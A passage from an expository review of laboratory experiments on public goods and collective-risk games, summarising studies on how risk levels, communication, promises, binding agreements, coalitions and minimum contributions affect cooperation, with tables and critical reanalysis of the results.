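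In the other version, each unit given counted as 1.5 units towards the target in the first three rounds, 1 in the middle three, and 0.5 in the last three. A player who gave 2 units in every round still contributed 18 towards the target, as in the standard game. But the group could reach the target with the fewest units if all five players gave the maximum of 4 in each of the first three rounds and then stopped. Each would then have given 12 units and kept 24, compared with the 18 each kept when the group reached the target with an equal split in the standard game.

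| | All contributions count equally | Early contributions count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Players giving nothing in round 1 | 9% | 2% |
| Units given in rounds 1 to 3, per group | 27.7 | 38.4 |
| Units given in rounds 7 to 9, per group | 25.8 | 16.1 |
| Amount counted towards the target of 90 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| Groups reaching the target | 53% | 63% |
| Average payoff | 13.1 | 14.9 |

Players responded to the new weights by giving more at the start and less at the end. With 30 groups in each version, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. Players did earn significantly more when early giving counted for more, but much of that increase came from the weights themselves. Wicker's figures add up to about 79 units given per group in that version, slightly less than the 81 in the standard version, and the weights raised the 79 to 90. The experiment therefore shows that people give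 earlier when early giving counts for more, but not that giving early helps a group coordinate. Groups also missed most of the possible gain, because they gave only about two-thirds of the 60 units they could have given in the first three rounds.

Wicker also simulated both versions, and 95 or 96 per cent of the simulated groups succeeded, compared with barely more than half of the real groups. The simulations are therefore a better guide to which habits earn higher payoffs than to how often people will reach a target.

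### When the risk rises or falls

Groups in these experiments meet once, for an hour or less, and face a single level of risk. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the risk changes after people have got used to it. Their 286 participants in Spain played online once a day for 28 days. Each day the researchers shuffled them into new groups of six and gave everyone 100 points. A group needed to contribute 300 points to avoid the risk of loss, so an equal share was 50. Some participants faced a 90 per cent risk for 14 days, then a 60 per cent risk for 14 days, and the others faced the opposite order.

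Every day, participants also answered three questions: how much one ought to contribute, how much they expected the others in their group to contribute, and how much they thought the others believed one ought to contribute. They earned extra points for accurate guesses about the others. The last two questions measure the two expectations on which Bicchieri bases her account of norms.

At a 90 per cent risk, participants gave 52.2 points on average and 75 per cent of groups reached the target. At 60 per cent, they gave 48.0 points and 48 per cent of groups reached it. This four-point difference matters so much because groups need an average of 50 to succeed. The lower success rate also fits the table of risks above, in which a player needs to be six times as confident in the others at 60 per cent as at 90.

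Some of the groups facing a 60 per cent risk would have been better off contributing nothing. Participants who gave 48 points kept 52, which was worth about 36 points on average because their groups succeeded 48 per cent of the time. If nobody had given anything, they would have averaged 40. Szekely and colleagues warn that a norm of contributing could do harm if the risk were below one half, but it seems from their figures that it can also do so at 60 per cent if groups miss the target too often.

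In June 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues repeated the experiment with 293 new participants (*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, 2024). They expected the pandemic to make people more cooperative, but the overall averages hardly changed. Participants gave 50.4 points, up from 49.6, and 63 per cent of groups succeeded, up from 62. The two experiments differed more when the researchers separated the results by the order of the risks. The last two columns of the table show how many points participants thought the others believed one ought to give.

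| Stage | Groups succeeding, 2018 | Groups succeeding, 2020 | What others think one ought to give, 2018 | What others think one ought to give, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, days 1 to 14 | 49% | 62% | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| then 90% risk | 67% | 81% | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| 90% risk, days 1 to 14 | 82% | 78% | 53.4 | 53.2 |
| then 60% risk | 47% | 31% | 51.2 | 49.7 |

Contributions rose when the risk rose, and in 2018 they rose at once. On their first day at 90 per cent, participants who had moved up from the lower risk gave 52.3 points, as much as those who had spent two weeks at 90 per cent. When the risk fell, the 2018 participants adjusted slowly. On their first day at 60 per cent they still gave 49.3 points, compared with 46.7 among people who had faced that risk all along, and their contributions then fell by about a third of a point per day. Szekely and colleagues conclude that high risk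 builds a strong norm, which keeps people contributing for a while after the risk falls.

The 2020 experiment didn't reproduce this slow decline. When the risk fell, contributions immediately dropped to 45.2 points, below the 50.0 given by participants who had started at the lower risk. Vriens and colleagues suggest that living through the pandemic had taught people to relax when a risk declines, though they call this speculation. The slow decline may also have been due to chance in the 2018 sample. The researchers ran one order of risks in June and the other in September, and 3 people left the June session while 20 left the September one. Because participants mixed every day, each session was effectively one community of about 140 people. The finding therefore depends on comparing two communities and is the project's least secure result.

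Beliefs about what others think one ought to give changed mainly when the risk fell. The averages in the table then dropped by 2.2 points in 2018 and 3.5 in 2020, a small change compared with the fall in the 2020 success rate from 78 to 31 per cent. When the risk rose, contributions increased but the averages hardly changed, rising by 0.1 points in 2018 and falling by 0.7 in 2020. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, reanalysed both experiments day by day. When the risk started high, contributions and people's views of what they themselves ought to give declined throughout, and both dropped when the risk fell. When the risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, a similar decline was followed by a sudden jump in contributions and in guesses about what the others would do and approve of. The jump in beliefs about others' approval barely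 shows in the table, which averages over two weeks at a time.

To test whether beliefs cause contributions, both teams asked participants on certain days how much they would give in four situations. One answer could count for real points, depending on which situation applied.

| What most of the group gives | What most of the group thinks one ought to give | Average contribution, 2018 | Average contribution, 2020 |
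|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 | under 50 | 34 | 31 |
| 50 or more | under 50 | 44 | 42 |
| under 50 | 50 or more | 49 | 49 |
| 50 or more | 50 or more | 52 | 49 |

Other people's opinions made a larger difference than their behaviour, although opinions alone add no points to the account. This is partly because people can respond differently to low giving when the group has to reach a threshold. In the linear game, conditional cooperators give less when others give little. In the 2020 experiment, some participants offered about 60 points to make up the shortfall when they expected low giving from a group that believed people should give 50. They went back to about 50 when they expected the others to contribute.

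Gavrilets and colleagues used the daily answers to estimate how much weight people gave to each consideration. Across these two experiments and two others on the use of a shared resource, run in Spain and China, people's own view of what they ought to do tended to count most and their material interest least. This ranking needs some caution because people may also adjust their view of what is right to fit what they have just done, which the researchers' model allows. Duty and interest are especially hard to separate in the collective-risk game, because a player who expects the other five to give 250 points in total both ought to give 50 and earns most by doing so.

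Most participants gave close to the equal share of 50 points regardless of what the others gave. In 2018, 37 per cent gave around 50 points in all four situations, and another 27 per cent gave around 50 but slightly less when the others gave more. In 2020 the two types together made up 65 per cent. The equal share is evidently a strong focal point when endowments are equal and the target is known, and whether a group succeeds depends on how far the remaining third fall below it.

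## Talk and pledges that bind nobody

In most of the experiments described so far, players couldn't speak to one another. Letting them talk doesn't change the payoffs, so if players care only about their own money, talk should affect what they do in some games but not others.

In the linear game with four players, 20 units each and *a* = 0.4, a player earns the most by giving nothing, even if all four have promised to give everything. This is true whether or not the player believes the other three. Free riders have as much reason as anyone else to make the promise, because they earn 0.4 from every unit they persuade the others to give. The promise therefore carries no information. Economists call messages that cost nothing and bind nobody cheap talk.

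Talk is more useful to the four households that need 40 units for a dredger. If one proposes 10 each and the others agree, nobody gains by lying, because the group would then go without the dredger, so the households have good reason to believe one another. But they can also use talk to bargain. If one household announces that it will pay 4 and no more, the others must either pay 12 each or do without the dredger. If they give in, the stubborn household ends with 46 instead of 40. In theory, talk can help a group settle on one of several equilibria, but not necessarily on the equal split.

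*Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang, 2020) shows that when members don't know how much a public good is worth to one another, there is no equilibrium in which free announcements reveal anything. If the group can exclude people who don't pay, as a club can, free announcements over enough rounds can lead to an efficient outcome.

These predictions assume that everyone is selfish and knows that everyone else is. Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, point out that talk can matter in the linear game if some players care about more than money, or if others merely suspect that they do. For example, players who strongly dislike earning more than the rest face a coordination problem, so talk could help them as it helps the households.

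### How large the effect is

In experiments, talk helps even in the linear game. In *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior* (1988), Isaac and Walker found that groups came significantly closer to the social optimum when their members could talk. David Sally reviewed 37 studies of such games in 1995. According to Bochet and Putterman, face-to-face talk had a stronger effect on cooperation than any other factor Sally examined, including the size of the gain from cooperating.

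Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 comparisons of games with and without communication. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. The figure was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Communication helped larger groups more than smaller ones, and whether it took place before or during the game made no significant difference.

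A newer meta-analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, found a smaller average effect of 0.46, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 0.59, across 191 comparisons from 76 studies. This average combines face-to-face talk with typed messages, which may be one reason for the difference. Results varied so much between studies that Jin and colleagues estimate the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.69 and 1.62, so talk won't help every group.

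They also found that talk helps more when players' interests conflict more. They measured agreement between interests by dividing a player's gain when everybody rather than nobody cooperates by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In the linear game with four players and *a* = 0.4, this is (32 − 20) ÷ (44 − 8), or 0.33. With *a* = 0.7 it is 0.75. Their estimate implies that talk raises cooperation by about 0.4 standard deviations more in the first game than in the second. If talk worked only by helping selfish players coordinate, one would expect the opposite. Part of the explanation may be that groups whose interests largely agree already cooperate without talking, which leaves less to improve.

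### Conversations, numbers and speeches

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, compared three ways of communicating in one linear game. Students at Brown University played ten rounds in groups of four, with 10 units per round and *a* = 0.4. Some groups talked in person once, for five minutes before the first round, and could not make threats or offer money. Others typed messages in an anonymous chat room. A third set could type only numbers for possible contributions, and could revise them as the others' numbers appeared.

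Face-to-face conversation raised contributions so much that also letting members punish one another made no significant difference. A chat room raised contributions substantially too, although its users couldn't see or hear one another. Exchanging numbers had no net effect on contributions.

The success of the chat room suggests that people don't need facial expressions or tone of voice to reach an agreement. Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann had concluded otherwise from a similar experiment, in which a video conference worked nearly as well as meeting in person but sound alone helped much less. Bochet and his co-authors suspect that sound alone helped less because each player sat in complete isolation, though neither team tested this.

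Bochet and Putterman also found that the groups that exchanged numbers varied widely around their average. Some cooperated more than the best of the silent groups, and others cooperated less than the worst of them. Players' actual contributions rose and fell with their own announcements and those of others. This helped groups whose members announced honestly and hurt groups in which someone announced a high number to get the others to contribute more.

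In a further version, players could follow their number with a ready-made, explicitly non-binding promise to contribute a certain amount. These promises still raised contributions and earnings significantly when players could also punish one another, but the evidence for a benefit without punishment was much weaker. A ready-made promise therefore does not fully replace a conversation, in which people can also explain the game, propose a plan and appeal to fairness.

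Talk can raise contributions even when it goes only one way. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one member of each group send the others a free-form message, and nobody could reply. Contributions rose substantially and varied less, and the effect of a single message lasted over later rounds. Groups therefore don't need to exchange promises to contribute more, and one person's suggestion may work partly by giving everyone the same number to aim for.

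Non-binding votes can also help groups in threshold games. In an experiment by Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, members with different contribution costs voted on a plan that nobody had to follow. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that unanimous votes helped groups agree on the best total and keep to it.

### Talk in threshold games

If a group needs only some of its members to contribute, talk could help it choose those with the lowest costs. Suppose three households each value a footbridge at 10, and two of them must help to build it. Helping would cost them 2, 4 and 9 respectively, but each knows only its own cost. The best outcome is for the first two households to build the bridge, but each household has a reason to overstate its cost so that the other two will do the work.

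Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, ran a similar game in which players privately knew their own endowments and could send one of two messages before deciding. Players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic about what they sent, and the results were mixed.

In *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (2017), Palfrey, Rosenthal and Nilanjan Roy later tested whether richer messages help. Players had private costs, and two of the three in each group had to contribute for the good to be provided. Some groups exchanged one of two messages, some chose from a larger set of numbers and others chatted freely in writing. Only free chat produced significant gains, and it brought groups up to the best outcome theoretically possible when people reveal their costs only if it suits them. So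 even where talk can help people coordinate, a choice between two messages may not be enough. The experiment doesn't show which part of the chat produced the gains.

### Sharing a mood

*Communicating sentiment and outlook* reports a collective-risk experiment in which the messages contained no plans. The participants, 351 students in Kunming, China, played Milinski's game in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each student started with 40 units, and groups had a target of 20 units per member, with a 50 per cent risk of loss if they missed it.

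Between rounds, players in about half of the groups answered up to five yes/no questions. They said whether they thought the group would reach its target, whether they were satisfied with the last round and with the game so far, and whether they wanted the group to give more. In later rounds they also said whether they thought the group could lose everything if it failed. Everyone then saw the majority's answer to each question, but not who had said what.

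| Group size | Groups without questions | Reached the target | Groups with questions | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | just over 50% | 10 | over 90% |
| 7 | 8 | over 30% | 8 | 60% |
| 11 | 8 | about 10% | 8 | about 20% |

The effect is significant when all group sizes are pooled, but for groups of 11 it amounts to roughly one extra success in eight. Two smaller replications, one with 126 people in northern China and one with 112 people from 33 countries, gave similar results.

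Groups with and without questions both tended to fall behind early. Without questions, the groups that failed gave up and ended far short. With questions, even the groups that failed recovered and ended with small deficits. At a 50 per cent risk, a player who has given 16 units after eight rounds has 24 left, which is worth 12 on average if the group fails, but that player keeps 20 for certain if everyone carries on. The questions therefore helped groups finish what they had started, though at that risk successful players did no better on average than if nobody had ever given anything.

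The researchers sorted players into three types by their contributions. Altruists gave an average of 2.96 units per round, cooperators 1.96 and free riders 0.77. Altruists and cooperators gave more as the game went on, and tended to say that the group would succeed, that they weren't satisfied and that it should give more. Free riders' contributions stayed roughly level. The researchers conclude that communication keeps willing players contributing but doesn't sway genuine free riders, and that climate negotiators may achieve more by encouraging goodwill than by persuading sceptics.

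The data don't establish the claim about free riders. The researchers assigned the types after the game, based on what players gave, so a free rider whom the questions led to cooperate would count as a cooperator. This probably happened, since 57.5 per cent of the altruists and cooperators were in groups with questions, although the groups with and without questions had almost equal numbers of players.

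The researchers also suggest that players exaggerated the risk, because 60.6 per cent answered yes when asked whether the group could lose everything. This is weak evidence, since at a 50 per cent risk yes was the correct answer to the question as worded.

### Why people keep promises

In the linear game, a promise is worth something only if people keep it at their own expense. They may do so because they feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to keep it, or because they dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a promise also raises expectations. In 2006 Charness and Dufwenberg found that people who made promises thought their partners expected more of them and acted accordingly, as both explanations predict.

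Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. Pairs of students exchanged short typed messages, and then a random draw put one student in each pair in charge. That student could take €14 and leave the partner nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five in six chance of €12. Most students had promised the generous choice. Vanberg then switched the partners in half of the pairs. The students in charge knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners didn't know. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else would therefore expect as much as an original partner who had received one.

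Of the students who had made a promise, 73 per cent chose generously when they still had the same partner. With a new partner, 54 per cent did if that partner had received a promise from someone else, and 52 per cent did if the partner had received none. The students in charge believed that new partners who had received a promise expected nearly as much generosity as old partners did, with no statistically significant difference. So raising a partner's expectations made almost no difference unless the student had raised them personally. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own promises, beyond any wish not to disappoint others.

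People seem to feel bound by a promise because they made it to someone, not only because they want to be consistent with themselves. *Why do people keep their promises?* (Schwartz, Spires and Young, 2018) reports an experiment in which promises affected behaviour only if they reached the other person. Promises that arrived after the other person had already decided whether to trust the promiser still had an effect, but a smaller one.

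A conversation also helps people judge who will contribute, which conditional cooperators need to know. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to measure how much this matters. Pairs in Amsterdam played a one-off game. Each player earned €8 if both cooperated and €4 if neither did, and a player earned €4 more by not cooperating, whatever the other did. The pairs differed in what they could do before choosing.

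| Before choosing | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| No meeting | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | only slightly more |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

Seeing the other person made little difference, so He and colleagues find no sign that talk works by making people feel closer. They attribute about 74 per cent of the total rise of 56 points to players recognising who would cooperate, and the remaining 26 per cent to the commitment that a promise creates. These shares depend on their analysis of what players believed about each other. A promise that most people keep also helps the listener predict what the speaker will do, so the 34 points that the table shows for allowing promises need not all come from commitment.

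In a separate test, He and colleagues classified players as selfish or social. Selfish players cooperated much less than social ones when the pair hadn't met, but the gap shrank or disappeared in the other versions. This also suggests that talk can influence free riders. But two people who sit face to face for two minutes can judge each other far more easily than members of a large group can, so recognition may matter less there.

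### When pledges fail

A pledge gives no information if everybody makes the same one regardless of what they will do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on uncertain thresholds, players pledged slightly more when the threshold was most uncertain than when they knew it exactly, but gave about half as much. Their pledges were reliable only where keeping them was already in each player's interest, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

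Unequal pledges cause a different problem, because members can see before the game starts that someone plans to give less than others. In the version of Bochet and Putterman's experiment that allowed punishment, players could announce punishments as well as contributions. They most threatened those who announced the lowest contributions, and those players then raised their announcements. A group that can't punish has to rely on persuasion, which is harder when members have good reasons to give different amounts, as rich and poor players do.

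Broken promises do the most damage early in a repeated game. Suppose three members of a group each announce 10 units, the fourth believes them and gives 10, and two of the three then give nothing. The fourth member earns 8, less than the 10 they would have kept if nobody had given. After this, conditional cooperators have reason to give less and ignore later announcements. This would explain why the worst of Bochet and Putterman's groups did worse than groups that had never exchanged numbers.

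A group might avoid this by knowing beforehand who keeps their promises. In *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2023) had two participants play a repeated online game with a third player, with pledges before they made their choices. An earlier promise-keeping game had shown whether the third player was more or less trustworthy, and only some pairs learned the result. Participants cooperated more when they knew the third player was trustworthy than when the third player was trustworthy but they didn't know it. Learning that the third player was less trustworthy didn't reduce cooperation, possibly because people are already suspicious of pledges from someone they know nothing about.

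## Binding agreements and minimum contributions

Pledges often fail because people can break them, but making them binding does little if each member still chooses what to promise independently of the others. In the linear game with *a* = 0.4, a selfish player loses 0.6 on every unit they commit, and so will promise nothing. Binding agreements help more when one member's commitment depends on what the others commit to, and experimenters have tried several ways of arranging this.

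### Three ways to negotiate

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three kinds of negotiation that resemble past or proposed approaches to climate treaties. Their 500 participants in Munich played five rounds in groups of four, which the computer reshuffled each round. In most groups, the four parties were unequal.

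| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on each unit that anyone invests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Endowment | 200 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Most the party can invest | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Group total above which the party gains nothing more | 340 | 340 | 300 | 300 |

Each unit invested returns 2.2 to the group until the total reaches 300. Beyond that, only A and B benefit, and their combined return of 0.8 per unit is less than the cost of investing it. The social optimum is therefore a total of 300.

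In each round, the parties first decided whether to join the negotiation. Those that joined had three minutes to post proposals, which they could replace at any time, and then made their commitments. Finally, all four parties chose how much to invest. Parties that had committed could invest more than they promised but not less, and parties that stayed out could invest any amount.

The groups differed in what they negotiated. With individual commitments, each participant promised their own contribution. With an agreed list, each participant proposed a list of contributions for the whole group, and a list took effect only if everyone committed to it. With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed a minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all.

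### Why a high proposal is safe

If A has made the lowest proposal and raises it by one unit, all the other participants must also invest one more unit. If all four parties take part, the total rises by 4 units, so A contributes 1 and gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a gain of 0.6. A gains 0.2 if three take part and loses 0.2 if two do. The table gives the same calculation for every party.

| Parties taking part | Gain to A or B | Gain to C | Gain to D |
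|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If all four take part, C and D want a minimum of 75, for a total of 300, while A and B want 85, for a total of 340. The lowest proposal sets the minimum, so the group contributes 75 each and reaches the social optimum. Each party can safely propose the minimum it wants, because its proposal takes effect unless somebody else proposes less, in which case it makes no difference.

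Under the lowest-proposal rule, a party that proposes 75 when another proposes 20 has to invest only 20, so it can make a high proposal without trusting the others. If it invests more than the minimum, every extra unit still benefits the group. In the weakest-link game, by contrast, players pay for a high number even if somebody else picks a low one, which is why large groups end up choosing 1.

An agreed list of contributions leaves much more to settle. Schmidt and Ockenfels show that when at least three parties negotiate, almost any list that leaves each participant better off than with no agreement is stable. The parties also can't solve this by choosing equal payoffs. If they invested 300 in total, the four would end with 860, or 215 each, but A would have to invest 105 and C 125, more than either can.

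Under the lowest-proposal rule, a party can still gain by staying out of the negotiation. If all four parties join, A ends with 200 − 75 + 0.4 × 300 = 245. If A stays out, the other three do best to commit to 80 each, and A ends with 200 + 0.4 × 240 = 296. The same calculation gives B, C and D gains of 51, 27 and 39 from being the only one to stay out, so selfish parties would not all join.

### What the groups achieved

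The table shows how many parties joined and how much all four parties committed and invested on average, as a percentage of the social optimum. Some groups negotiated agreements that anyone could break at no cost. Others had binding agreements among four identical parties, each with the average characteristics of A, B, C and D.

| | Individual commitments | Agreed list | One minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
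| **Unequal parties, binding** | | | |
| Joined | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Committed | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Invested | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Unequal parties, not binding** | | | |
| Joined | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Committed | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Invested | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| **Equal parties, binding** | | | |
| Joined | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| Committed | 37% | 42% | 49% |
| Invested | 41% | 58% | 57% |

When unequal parties negotiated binding agreements, groups that negotiated a single minimum contribution invested nearly twice as much as the others. When all four parties joined, they committed to 96 per cent of the optimum. Groups that negotiated a list committed to 87 per cent of the optimum when they reached an agreement, but only 43 per cent of their negotiations succeeded. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the failures, since most participants disagreed afterwards that they had needed longer.

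When agreements weren't binding, selfish parties would be expected to invest nothing under any of the three rules. The groups with one minimum still invested 52 per cent of the optimum, significantly more than the other groups invested even with binding agreements. When people who made individual commitments could break them, their commitments rose from 40 to 65 per cent, but their investments fell from 45 to 34 per cent. Enforcement raised investments most in the groups with one minimum, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for individual commitments and 14 for the list.

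The single minimum lost its advantage over the list when the parties were identical. Schmidt and Ockenfels explain that identical parties can easily agree on a list in which each invests 75, and conclude that the lack of such a focal point is the main reason the list did badly among unequal parties. This explains only part of the change. Investment under the list rose by 10 points, and negotiators still failed to agree about half the time, while investment under the single minimum fell by 26 points, largely because fewer parties joined. Fewer may have joined because a party in the equal groups could gain 58.5 by being the only one to stay out, more than any party could gain in the unequal groups. The control therefore shows that the ranking of the rules depends on the group, and that the lowest-proposal rule is vulnerable when parties can gain a lot by staying out.

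### Who joins a coalition

Economists had long expected such agreements to attract few members. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this prediction with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for ten rounds. A player who gave q earned 10 times the group's total contribution, minus q², so each extra unit cost the giver more than the last. A selfish player gives 5, and if all ten do this, each earns 475. At the social optimum, everyone gives 50 and earns 2,500.

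Suppose some of the players form a coalition in which each member gives the amount that is best for the members as a whole, which is 5 units times the number of members. In a coalition of four, each member gives 20 and earns 700. If one member leaves, that player gives only 5 and earns 775, while the remaining three cut back to 15 each. In a coalition of three, a member earns 575 by either staying or leaving, so no one has a reason to leave. Theory therefore predicts a coalition of three. If the coalition requires only half as much from its members, the same reasoning predicts six.

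The table compares these two coalitions with groups that had no agreement and with two versions of the lowest-proposal rule. The last two columns show the share of the possible gain over selfish play that the groups achieved.

| Rule | Average members | Average contribution | Share of possible gain, all rounds | Share of possible gain, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 12.3 | 21% | 12% |
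| Coalition, full demand | 3.5 | 12.1 | 24% | 20% |
| Coalition, half the demand | 3.2 | 8.5 | 12% | 11% |
| Coalition, lowest proposal binds members | 5.1 | 14.8 | 29% | 24% |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten players | – | 22.1 | 47% | 58% |

The prediction was about right for the full demand, but under the half demand only about three players joined instead of the predicted six. The easier terms attracted no extra members, and the few who joined gave less, so these groups did worse than groups with no agreement.

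Letting members propose the minimum raised the average coalition size to five. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining is less risky under this rule because members see how many others have joined before they decide how much to demand. On average, members gave 83 per cent of what the full demand would have required, partly because some gave more than the binding minimum. But the rule doesn't remove the conflict between having many members and asking a lot of them, since larger coalitions chose a smaller fraction of the full demand and players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum.

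### Refusing to let others ride free

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied an agreement that required members to contribute everything they had. Groups of four played a linear game for 20 rounds. In each round, players could volunteer for an organisation that would fine members whatever they held back. After seeing who had volunteered, the volunteers could set it up only by unanimous vote. Members shared the running costs, and non-members could contribute any amount.

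With 20 units each, *a* = 0.4 and negligible running costs, three members who give everything earn 24 each, compared with 20 if nobody gives. They therefore gain by forming the organisation, even though the fourth player, who gives nothing, earns 44. Two members would earn only 16 each, so the organisation needs at least three to be worthwhile. Theory predicts that exactly three will join.

By the final rounds, 70 to 100 per cent of groups had an organisation, and on average about three-quarters of these included all four players. Volunteers often voted against going ahead when somebody had stayed out, although they would have earned more by going ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's formula could explain these votes. A member of a three-player organisation earns 24 but is 20 units behind the outsider, so the member's utility is 24 − α × 20/3, where α is the aversion to being behind. This is below 20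 for anyone whose α is above 0.6.

These refusals have a useful effect, because a player who expects the others to vote no can't gain by staying out. Rules that set a minimum number of members work in the same way. If an agreement needs all four players, someone who refuses to join ends with 20 instead of 32. If it needs only three, each player would prefer to be the one left out. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, compare a rule that requires everyone, one that requires only part of the group, and one that tries for everyone first and settles for part of the group if that fails. Full participation is the most effective once a group has achieved it. A weaker rule may not be easier to satisfy, since the groups that Kosfeld's team studied often turned down partial agreements. A fallback could also weaken the first attempt, because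 players who know that the group will settle for three have less reason to join when it asks for four.

In the experiment in McEvoy's *Not It*, ten players could join an agreement or formally opt out at any moment while seeing what the others had done. The agreement took effect if enough of them joined, and otherwise nobody paid. In theory, players should race to opt out, leaving the last ones to carry the cost. When the agreement needed three members, most of the early movers joined, and it took effect 96 per cent of the time. When it needed six, which raised both the cost of contributing and the gain from free riding, most of the early movers opted out, and it took effect only 62 per cent of the time. Each failure left all ten players worse off than a successful agreement would have.

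The high success rate among groups of four did not carry over to larger groups under the same rule. When Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) increased the group from four people to eight or twelve, the organisations almost never formed. Fewer individuals were willing to be bound, and those who were willing struggled to reach a unanimous decision. The coalitions in Magdeburg did form in groups of ten, but their members didn't have to contribute everything or get every other member's approval before going ahead.

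### Minimums imposed or chosen

A government can avoid the membership problem by imposing a minimum on everyone, as some towns do when they require households to sort their rubbish. People who would have given more might then treat the minimum as sufficient and give less, which economists call crowding out.

Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, tested this in Beijing. Groups of four played a one-off linear game with 20 tokens each and *a* = 0.6, with and without a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens. In the first experiment, the researchers imposed the minimum on 144 participants. In the second, 96 participants said whether they wanted a minimum, and the computer applied the choice of a randomly selected member of each group.

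If a minimum only raises lower contributions to the required level and leaves the others unchanged, one can calculate the new average from what participants gave without it. The table compares this predicted average with the actual one.

| Minimum | Who decided | Average without the minimum | Expected if it only lifts those below | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | researchers | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
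| 7 | researchers | 8.4 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | a group member | 6.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 7 | a group member | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

The higher minimum raised contributions by more than the requirement alone explains, while the lower one barely raised them. With a minimum of 2 tokens, participants who had given more than 2 without it cut their contributions from 10.8 to 9.1 tokens. Those who had given 2 or less raised theirs to 4.5, well above the minimum. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people treat a minimum as a reference point, so a low one leads generous people to give less.

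This is plausible, but the design can't rule out a simpler explanation. People's choices vary from one game to the next, so whatever the minimum, those who happened to give a lot in one game will tend to give less in the other, and those who gave little will tend to give more. A group that played twice without a minimum would have shown how much of the change came from this variation. The comparison of overall averages avoids this problem, and it gives good evidence that a minimum of 7 helps but hardly any that a minimum of 2 does.

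Choosing the minimum made little difference to the totals. In the second experiment, neither minimum significantly reduced what the generous participants gave. Two-thirds of participants wanted the minimum of 2 and 88 per cent wanted the minimum of 7. Those who wanted a minimum were also more generous, so comparing groups that adopt a rule with groups that reject it would overstate the rule's effect. The researchers ran the two experiments at different times, which is another reason to be cautious about the differences between them.

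Other experimenters have mostly reached the same conclusion. Reviewing earlier work, Schmidt and Ockenfels report that minimum contributions promote cooperation whether a group chooses them or an authority imposes them, citing *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels* (2018), by Martinsson and Persson. They also note that in some experiments a minimum crowded out some giving, usually a small amount.

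A minimum project size, unlike a minimum contribution, does not oblige each person to pay, so the group still has to work out who will. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, gave groups in a one-off game a target below which the good would not be provided. The imposed target at best did not help, and it often made things worse. In theory it should help by turning a cooperation problem into a coordination problem, but the players often failed to coordinate.

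### A unanimous vote under an uncertain target

A group that faces a fixed target could decide each member's share by a binding vote. The earlier experiment at Kent, in which groups had to write identical lists, showed that unanimity can take many rounds. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, made the task harder by adding uncertainty about the target.

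The 240 participants played in groups of five. Each had 25 units of money and could contribute up to 10 towards a target that was equally likely to be any whole number from 16 to 24. If the group fell short, each member lost 10 units. In some groups, contributing a unit cost each member 1. In others, it cost three of the members 1.25 each and the other two 0.77 each. Some groups voted on a full list of members' contributions, and others voted first on the total and then on how to divide it. These groups could hold up to ten ballots, and if they failed to agree unanimously, nobody contributed. The remaining groups had no vote and played the game ten times.

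| | Reached the target, equal costs | Reached the target, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the whole list | 100% | 88% |
| Vote on the total, then on shares | 88% | 88% |
| No vote, first round | 38% | 38% |
| No vote, last round | 25% | 75% |

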